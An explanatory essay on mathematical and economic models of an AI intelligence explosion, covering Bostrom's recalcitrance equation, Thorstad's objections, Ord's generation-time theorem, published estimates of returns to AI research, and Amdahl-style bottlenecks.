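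Being good at something is different from being good at improving it, and the difference is a practical problem in current AI research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent from its *improver*, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. An agent can keep getting better while its improver stays as people built it, just as a pupil can learn more every year from a teacher who never gets better at teaching.

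The computer scientist Toby Walsh had made a similar complaint years before. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes his view that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. Walsh added that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still change by only a bounded amount, as it would if each gain were half the last.

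### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom treats the same problem as a contest between effort and difficulty. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine's intelligence grows at a speed given by

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the machine, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose that the machine does its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

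- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, effort and difficulty cancel out, and intelligence climbs in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

Bostrom bases the last case on the history of computing. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. If constant effort produces exponential growth, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Now let the machine join in, starting with as much design effort as all the people together. With *t* in months and *I* starting at 1,

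*I* = 1 ÷ (2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1).

This formula gives the figures in Bostrom's model, with intelligence doubling in about 7.5 months and going to infinity at 18.

Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years) took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that the intelligence of computers has risen in step with their hardware. Thorstad thinks that once both assumptions are corrected, Bostrom's equation no longer supports even exponential growth.

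Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as software that absorbs the whole Library of Congress, or a single programming insight that leads straight to superintelligence. Thorstad finds the first plausible but modest, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and its benefits have been limited. He thinks the second restates the hope that Bostrom was supposed to justify.

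The eighteenfold rise in difficulty would not stop an explosion if research effort rose faster. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Bostrom assumes that research effort would rise in proportion to the transistors once machines do the research. If it had done so over this period, three million times the effort would have met problems eighteen times as hard, and growth would have sped up enormously. But this calculation assumes that twice the transistors do twice the research, which is the assumption Thorstad has the best reason to attack.

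### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's wider case against a singularity has five parts. First, sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Third, a single slow step can hold up the whole process. Fourth, physical limits eventually apply to any kind of hardware. Fifth, exponential growth in computing power has mostly produced linear gains on tests of ability.

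He claims that these considerations put the burden of proof on advocates of the explosion hypothesis, and that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't met it. He doesn't conclude that an explosion is physically impossible.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a response by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is much less vulnerable to Thorstad's objections. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and measurements from machine learning.

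This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to dismiss the danger, but it does less to support the claim that a singularity is inevitable, which is stronger than the claim Thorstad attacks.

### The growth exponent

Much of this argument fits into one equation. Let *A* be some measure of the capability of AI systems, and let

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*.

The left side is the speed at which *A* grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent *p* determines how strongly the present level of capability feeds back into further growth. To solve the equation, divide both sides by *A*^*p* and add up the time that each small gain takes. Starting from *A*₀, the results for three values of *p* are:

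- *p* = 1/2: *A* = (√*A*₀ + *kt*/2)², which is quadratic growth
- *p* = 1: *A* = *A*₀e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth
- *p* = 2: *A* = *A*₀ ÷ (1 − *kA*₀*t*), which is a hyperbola

In the last formula, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*kA*₀), and *A* goes to infinity. This is a mathematical singularity. With *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.1 a year, all three curves start out growing by 10% a year:

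| | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1/2 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 12.3 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 148 |
| *p* = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | – |

The boundary is at 1 because doublings get faster only when *p* is above 1. When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. When *p* is 1, they all take equally long. When *p* is 1/2, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Diminishing returns of this kind keep lowering the percentage growth rate, but *A* still rises without limit.

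Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where the exponent comes from in recent models of AI research. They start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* the level of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive *β*, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

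Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If *A* is their efficiency and *C* is the amount of computing power they run on, the total labour is *L* = *CA*. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting *CA* in place of *L* and holding *C* fixed gives the original growth equation again, with

*p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth blows up when *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5 give *p* = 1.2, so growth blows up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *p* is 0.9 and the growth rate declines. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, *r*, which researchers have tried to estimate from past progress. *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is, but the two numbers differ. In the first example, *p* is 1.2 and *r* is 1.4.

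*Rebooting the Singularity* also assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. When one of the paper's authors presented it online, a critic objected that people bring different ideas and training to a laboratory, whereas copies of one AI system are identical. The author asked readers to imagine duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies could retrain and work on separate problems, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less able ones. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

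Both effects are real, and they change *λ* in opposite directions. They are unlikely to cancel exactly, so a model that assumes they do should probably have a wide margin of error.

These models also differ from Good's idea in that they describe an explosion in efficiency, where the same chips run more and more researchers of the same quality. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He notes that the *intelligence* explosion itself still has no model.

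### Growth that only looks infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. At some point the equation stops describing the world, most simply because a brake that was always there begins to matter. The standard example is the logistic curve:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

The first term alone would give exponential growth. The second is tiny while *A* is small, but it grows faster than the first and cancels it when *A* reaches *K*, the level of the plateau. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year, an exponential curve reaches 7.4 after 20 years, and a logistic curve with a plateau at 1,000 reaches 7.3. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart. After 100 years, the exponential curve has passed 22,000, while the logistic curve is at 957 and close to its plateau.

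It is also possible for growth to beat every exponential without ever blowing up. In the equation with powers of *A*, this cannot happen: any *p* above 1 leads to infinity eventually, although with *p* = 1.001 and the starting values in the table it takes 10,000 years. But consider

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*.

If *B* is the natural logarithm of *A*, the equation becomes d*B*/d*t* = *kB*. *B* therefore grows exponentially, and *A* is an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. Starting from 2 with *k* = 0.1 a year, *A* reaches about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and 1.1 million after thirty.

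Such an equation could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of *A*, because having more colleagues to learn from helps slightly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose books did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this equation for roughly this reason. He thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

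Ord gives a general test for whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and *f* is always positive, the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) over all higher values of *A*. If that integral is finite, *A* blows up. The integral is finite when *f*(*A*) is *A*², infinite when it is *A* log *A*, and finite again when it is *A*(log *A*)², so one more factor of log *A* can be enough to cause a blow-up. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction between growth that becomes infinite at a definite date and growth that is merely faster than exponential.

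The test depends on every higher value of *A*, so no finite run of measurements can show whether a feedback loop passes it. Suppose a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the capability would grow very rapidly but never become infinite, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola.

### When a hyperbola fits

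In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found an equation that matched estimates of the world's population going back about two thousand years. With *t* as the year, the population was

179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

This is almost exactly the curve for *p* = 2, and it goes to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The world's population was about 8.3 billion when that date passed three weeks ago.

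The equation was fairly accurate at first. For 1975, fifteen years after publication, it gives 3.6 billion people. The actual population was about 4 billion, which put it ahead of a curve that led to infinity. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion, more than three times the real number.

The hyperbola came from a feedback loop between population and technology. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives a similar explanation for the world economy, whose growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. The loop broke with the demographic transition, when richer societies began to have fewer children and rising output no longer produced more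 people in the old proportion.

Sceptics and believers can both use this history, and I find no contradiction between their arguments. Sceptics can point out that an equation can fit many centuries of data and have a sensible explanation, yet fail within a lifetime because of a change it left out. Believers can reply that growth has accelerated before, which makes accelerating growth less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests. AI could also repair the broken link, since people can turn extra output into extra AI researchers without waiting for anyone to have children.

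Thorstad requires growth to be *sustained*. In the discussion below *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, a reader asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. The answer was that a short acceleration gives something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents. On Vinge's definition, the reader has the stronger argument, provided that growth reaches that point before it stops.

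Some measures of AI can be infinite, unlike a population. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. After nine months it fails on one task in every 100. After ten months it never fails, so the number of tasks between failures is infinite. A graph of this number has the same shape as the *p* = 2 curve in the table, although the success rate has simply risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

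The time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Taking logarithms, however, never creates or removes a mathematical singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together.

### Improvement comes in rounds

All the growth equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain in an AI system's ability immediately speeding up the design of its successor. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether a blow-up is possible.

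Suppose each round of improvement lasts one unit of time and adds *A*² to capability, where *A* is the capability at the start of the round. A system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Capability grows very fast, but it is still finite after every round. In the continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², a system that also starts at 1 reaches infinite capability at time 1, when the system that improves in rounds has only reached 2.

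A different formula for the gains would not change this, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity by that date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds.

This is possible only if the generation times have a finite sum, which requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough. Generations that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take 2 years in total. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the generations never all finish. Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.

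The gains must also add up without bound, which can happen even if each is smaller than the last. If the rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is unlimited, but if they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, capability never rises by more than 2.

Ord proves that capability has a mathematical singularity if and only if both conditions hold. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds take place before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and capability passes every level before then.

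Ord uses two extreme cases to show that doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Capability starts at 1 and rises to 2, 8 and 2,048. After the fourth round, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the rounds don't get shorter quickly enough.

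In the second case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to capability. This does reach a singularity after about 100 years. But at the halfway point capability has risen by only about 69, and each round is already shorter than the time light takes to cross an atom, which is too short for any computer to complete it.

The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that any curve of AI progress will go to infinity. But in these cases, growth without a singularity would still transform the world long before anyone noticed that it was finite.

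Forecasters often track doubling time instead, but Ord argues that it can mislead because it depends on both how long a round takes and how much it adds. If every round takes a year but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even though a blow-up is impossible. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### A floor under the generation time

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published the calculation that Chalmers recounts, in which computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. This satisfies both of Ord's conditions, because the times add up to a finite total while the speed rises without limit.

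Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one.

| Time since the start | Speed, no floor | Speed, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 2 |
| 36 months | 4 | 4 |
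| 46.5 months | 32 | 32 |
| 48 months | infinite | 64 |
| 60 months | – | 262,144 |

The two histories are identical for almost four years. After that, growth with the floor is only exponential, doubling every month. That is still a 4,096-fold increase every year, so the floor removes the mathematical singularity but doesn't make the process slow.

If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, the type of growth depends on the gain per round. A fixed percentage gain produces exponential growth, while a fixed absolute gain produces linear growth. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

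Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how long each cycle takes. Some feedback loops in AI research take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software that organises its work. But that software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would probably run out unless something else improved too. Designing a better training process takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these considerably without bringing any close to zero.

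A government could also impose a minimum time per round, such as the 60-to-90-day wait between models that Amodei wants the law to require. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most six rounds a year. Capability could still grow 64-fold in a year if each round doubled it, so the rule would restrain growth only weakly unless the gain per round were modest.

### From explosion to plateau

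Ord combines the two kinds of limit, on generation time and on capability, into a sequence he considers plausible. He assumes that each round raises capability by a fixed percentage until the system nears its ceiling.

0. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI systems take over more of the work. Rounds get shorter, the growth rate climbs, and the curve is steeper than any exponential.
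2. The generation time reaches its floor. Research is fully automated, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
3. Capability nears its ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

In the example with the one-month floor, the second of these periods lasts 46.5 months and raises computing speed to 32 times its starting level. If there were a ceiling at a million times the starting level, the third period would need only about 15 months to bring speed near it. A hyperbola would describe the early part of this history very well but would be wrong about everything after it.

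Ord's sequence is a sketch, without dates or measurements. The growth rate might never rise much in phase 1, or progress might reach its ceiling before research is fully automated. He lists several possible ceilings, from the data available for training to the limits of intelligence itself. If one of them lay only slightly above human ability, all four phases could happen without producing anything Vinge would have called a singularity.

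If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks even that would be fast enough to be dangerous.

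## What has been measured about returns to AI research

Once machines do AI research, whether the research speeds up or slows down depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the research workforce grows. Economists had measured this in other industries before AI could do any research.

### Why research gets harder

Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to discover the easy ones first. AI developers have already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two of these gains, which came from removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

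Economists measure this effect using research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that it was falling in every case they examined. Their best-known example is Moore's law, where research effort rose eighteenfold. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years. Thorstad cites a similar fall in drug discovery, equivalent to a halving roughly every nine years.

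Ideas were getting harder to find both in chipmaking and in the American economy as a whole, but added research effort achieved far more in chipmaking. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. For the American economy, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about 0.27 of a doubling in productivity.

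### How AI labour changes Jones's conclusion

This ratio of doublings is *r*, the returns to research effort, and it comes from Jones's equation. Dividing both sides of that equation by *A* gives the growth rate of a technology:

growth rate of *A* = *δL*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*.

Economists call the duplicated work that lowers *λ* stepping on toes, and the using up of ideas that *β* measures fishing out.

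For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise at the same rate:

*λ* × growth rate of *L* = *β* × growth rate of *A*.

Technology therefore grows *r* = *λ*/*β* times as fast as the number of researchers. Jones concluded that exponential progress requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. He suggested that technology itself had made this possible by allowing the population to grow.

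AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth can. If their number rises in proportion to efficiency, the same equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.

The growth exponent *p* is 1 + *β*(*r* − 1), so it depends on both *r* and *β*. If *r* is 1.2, then *p* is 1.1 when *β* is 0.5 and 1.2 when *β* is 1. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and *β* affects how sharply.

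### Either side of the threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers.

Suppose an AI research workforce starts out producing one paper a month and doubles each time efficiency doubles. If the first three doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, and if that pattern continues, efficiency goes to infinity eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers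 as the last, because the workforce only doubles.

In general, if researchers don't duplicate each other's work (*λ* = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the time it takes is multiplied by

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

This is about 0.89 when *r* is 1.2 and about 1.19 when *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, the total times are:

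| *r* | Length of each doubling | 32-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times the last | 7.3 months | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1 | same as the last | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times the last | 4.0 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity after 9.2 months, so something the equation leaves out would have to limit growth before then. When *r* is 0.8, growth slows but never stops. The two cases look fairly similar at first, since a 32-fold gain takes four months in the first and a little over seven in the second, but they differ enormously by the time efficiency has risen a millionfold.

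An *r* below 1 would rule out runaway growth, but AI software could still improve dramatically. Forethought calculates that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, the software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Progress that fast might be enough for a technological singularity in Vinge's sense, if it began near the human level.

### The published estimates

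AI systems do not yet do all of AI research, so economists estimate *r* from the work of human researchers. They need to measure how efficient the software has become and how much effort went into it.

The most detailed records come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They used the playing strength of successive versions to work out how much less computing power each needed to match earlier ones. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on a shared testing platform.

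Stockfish's efficiency rose by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. This division is valid only if effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into balance. Stockfish's progress was irregular, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Erdil and colleagues got an *r* of 0.83 when they fitted a statistical model that allows for jumps and random fluctuations. The same records therefore imply accelerating growth under the first method and growth that fades under the second. The statistical model deserves more trust, but Erdil and colleagues warn that further checks could overturn their finding that testing affected progress at all.

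Other fields have much poorer data. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, with efficiency doubling every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about *r* and calculated which values best fit these figures. They did the same for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and for two older kinds of software. One solves logic problems, and the other does linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources.

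In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied a similar method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of papers. They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimates on computer vision, while Eth and Davidson compared rates of progress in several fields with the growth in research effort.

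The newest estimate, from October 2026, is Tadepalli's, which is based mainly on the cost of running AI models rather than training them. Efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading AI laboratories about 1.24 times a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Tadepalli treats an *r* above 1 as only one of two conditions for an explosion. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, *r* was above 1 in 56% of runs.

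| Estimate | Based on | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
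| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges are 90% or 95% intervals. Nearly all the central estimates are above 1, which is mild evidence for acceleration. But the table contains fewer independent results than it seems to. Three of the estimates are for computer vision, and Ho worked on two of those.

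### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in *r*, since there is no reason chess programs and language models should have the same value. Much of the rest arises because it is hard to decide what to count.

Research effort is hard to measure because ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that papers on language alone capture the effort behind language models, but counting every paper on vision would include a great deal of irrelevant work. Counting the staff of AI companies is also imperfect, because the companies borrow ideas from universities.

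These choices can greatly change the estimate of *r*. If the research community relevant to language models has grown only half as fast as the laboratories' staff, Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 would double to about 2.1. Ho and Whitfill got an *r* of 1.89 by counting papers, but when they instead combined OpenAI's staff with the computing power it used, the growth rates they report imply an *r* slightly below 1.

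Progress is no easier to measure. Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, and the highest is about thirteen times the lowest. With the same staff figures, each estimate used alone would give a different value of *r*, ranging from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate leaves out improvements that depend on the scale of training, which account for most of the gains from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli found that the rate of software progress was the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion would happen.

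Most of the published estimates measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. More efficient training can produce a more capable model from the same chips, but there is very little evidence on how many ordinary researchers a more capable AI researcher is worth.

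Most of the ranges include 1 because the data contain so little information. Bloom and colleagues had 67 years of figures for the American economy, but research effort and productivity rose almost in step. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating *λ* from *β*, these figures are equivalent to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. It would be very strange if research had no effect, so the problem is more likely the way effort was measured. That weakens the figures for the economy as a whole, and similar doubts apply to the case for Moore's law.

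Only the ranges for language models and logic problems are entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it. The language model result is the most relevant to AI research, but it depends on counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that allowing for a fixed supply of computing power could reduce all their estimates by two-thirds, which would put them below 1.

### How quickly research might accelerate

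In its September briefing, GovAI concluded that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but stressed that the data are limited and the models simplified. It also used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast one would be. Averaged over their three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

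GovAI started from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be slightly more than ten times as fast as it is today. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

The 17-month figure depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. In the version of Jones's equation that Ord uses, *λ* cannot be above 1. With *r* still at 1.39, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if *λ* is 1 and about 32 months if *λ* is 0.7. The acceleration still happens in both cases, but existing data cannot determine its timing because they barely distinguish *λ* from *β*.

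On the other hand, GovAI's starting point might be too cautious. Its calculation begins at today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research could suddenly have the equivalent of millions of extra researchers. Forethought guesses that this alone might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took six weeks, everything in GovAI's calculation would happen three times as fast.

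The uncertainty in *r* is more serious than either of these points. If *r* were 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, each doubling would take longer than the last from the beginning, and this feedback loop would never bring research to ten times its starting pace.

### Why past returns may not last

All of these estimates cover years when human researchers had rapidly growing computing power. Some of their best ideas, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The extra chips may therefore explain part of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers. If so, *r* would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays fixed.

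Other omissions may make these estimates too low. According to GovAI, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. Most also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, more intelligent AI systems would contribute more to research than the estimates imply.

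Most of the estimates of *r* come from fields that were improving quickly, so they might make future progress look too promising. Forethought cites a broad analysis of algorithms, which found that close to half of the types it covered had barely become more efficient over several decades, at least for very large problems. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI has recently been among the fast improvers, but if AI research later had to switch to a different approach, the new one might not improve as easily.

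Jones's equation might also fail during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion could multiply that number by thousands within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not do that in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

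Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments instead of more analysis of historical data. For instance, researchers could test how much recent progress came from better training data, but existing studies cannot vary the data and the algorithms separately, so this would take new experiments. They think the evidence for a software intelligence explosion would be weaker if most of the progress came from data.

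GovAI acknowledges that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because physics and the nature of computation limit how efficient software can become. The important question is how much progress happens first. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 1.2 for ten doublings, then drops to 0.8. The tenth doubling takes about eleven days. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, but none takes a full month until the sixteenth. By the end of the sixteenth, a little over ten months after the start, efficiency has risen more than 65,000-fold, provided that much improvement was possible.

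## Steps that could hold the whole loop back

GovAI's estimate of a tenfold acceleration in about 17 months assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows it down. If people still have to do part of the work, or if AI researchers have to wait for computers, those steps could limit the overall speed no matter how fast the rest becomes.

### Amdahl's arithmetic

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do for a program. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and more processors do nothing to shorten them. The same arithmetic applies to any process with several steps. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

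1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do the work that fills 90 of them. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and the whole is about nine times faster. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the whole is only ten times faster. Better AI can't raise that figure unless it also shortens the last 10 days.

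The fraction in this formula is a share of *time*, but AI companies often publish other shares. GovAI reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. That 80% can't be used as the fraction in the formula, because researchers also spend time deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. Thomas Kwa of METR applies a version of Amdahl's argument to Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of the staff's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the output, because each piece of code still needs its share of the other work. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

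Someone who expects an explosion can reply that the 10 slow days could be shortened too. Once the whole project takes only those 10 days, halving them doubles the overall speed, so a company has a strong reason to put its AI systems to work on them. If the share of the original work that AI can do rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times and then to 1,000 times. Amdahl's law rules out runaway growth only if some part of the work stays slow permanently.

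### How far one kind of work can replace another

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production needs many tasks that complement each other, and machines gradually take them over. Rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain economy-wide growth while other essential tasks lag behind. The automated tasks become so cheap that most spending goes to the lagging ones. The economist William Baumol had noticed this in the performing arts. A string quartet needs four musicians however productive factories become, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

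How tight the limit is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is close to zero for taxis and drivers, because a second driver in the same taxi carries no extra passengers. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a fixed supply of the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and output can keep rising even if only one of them increases.

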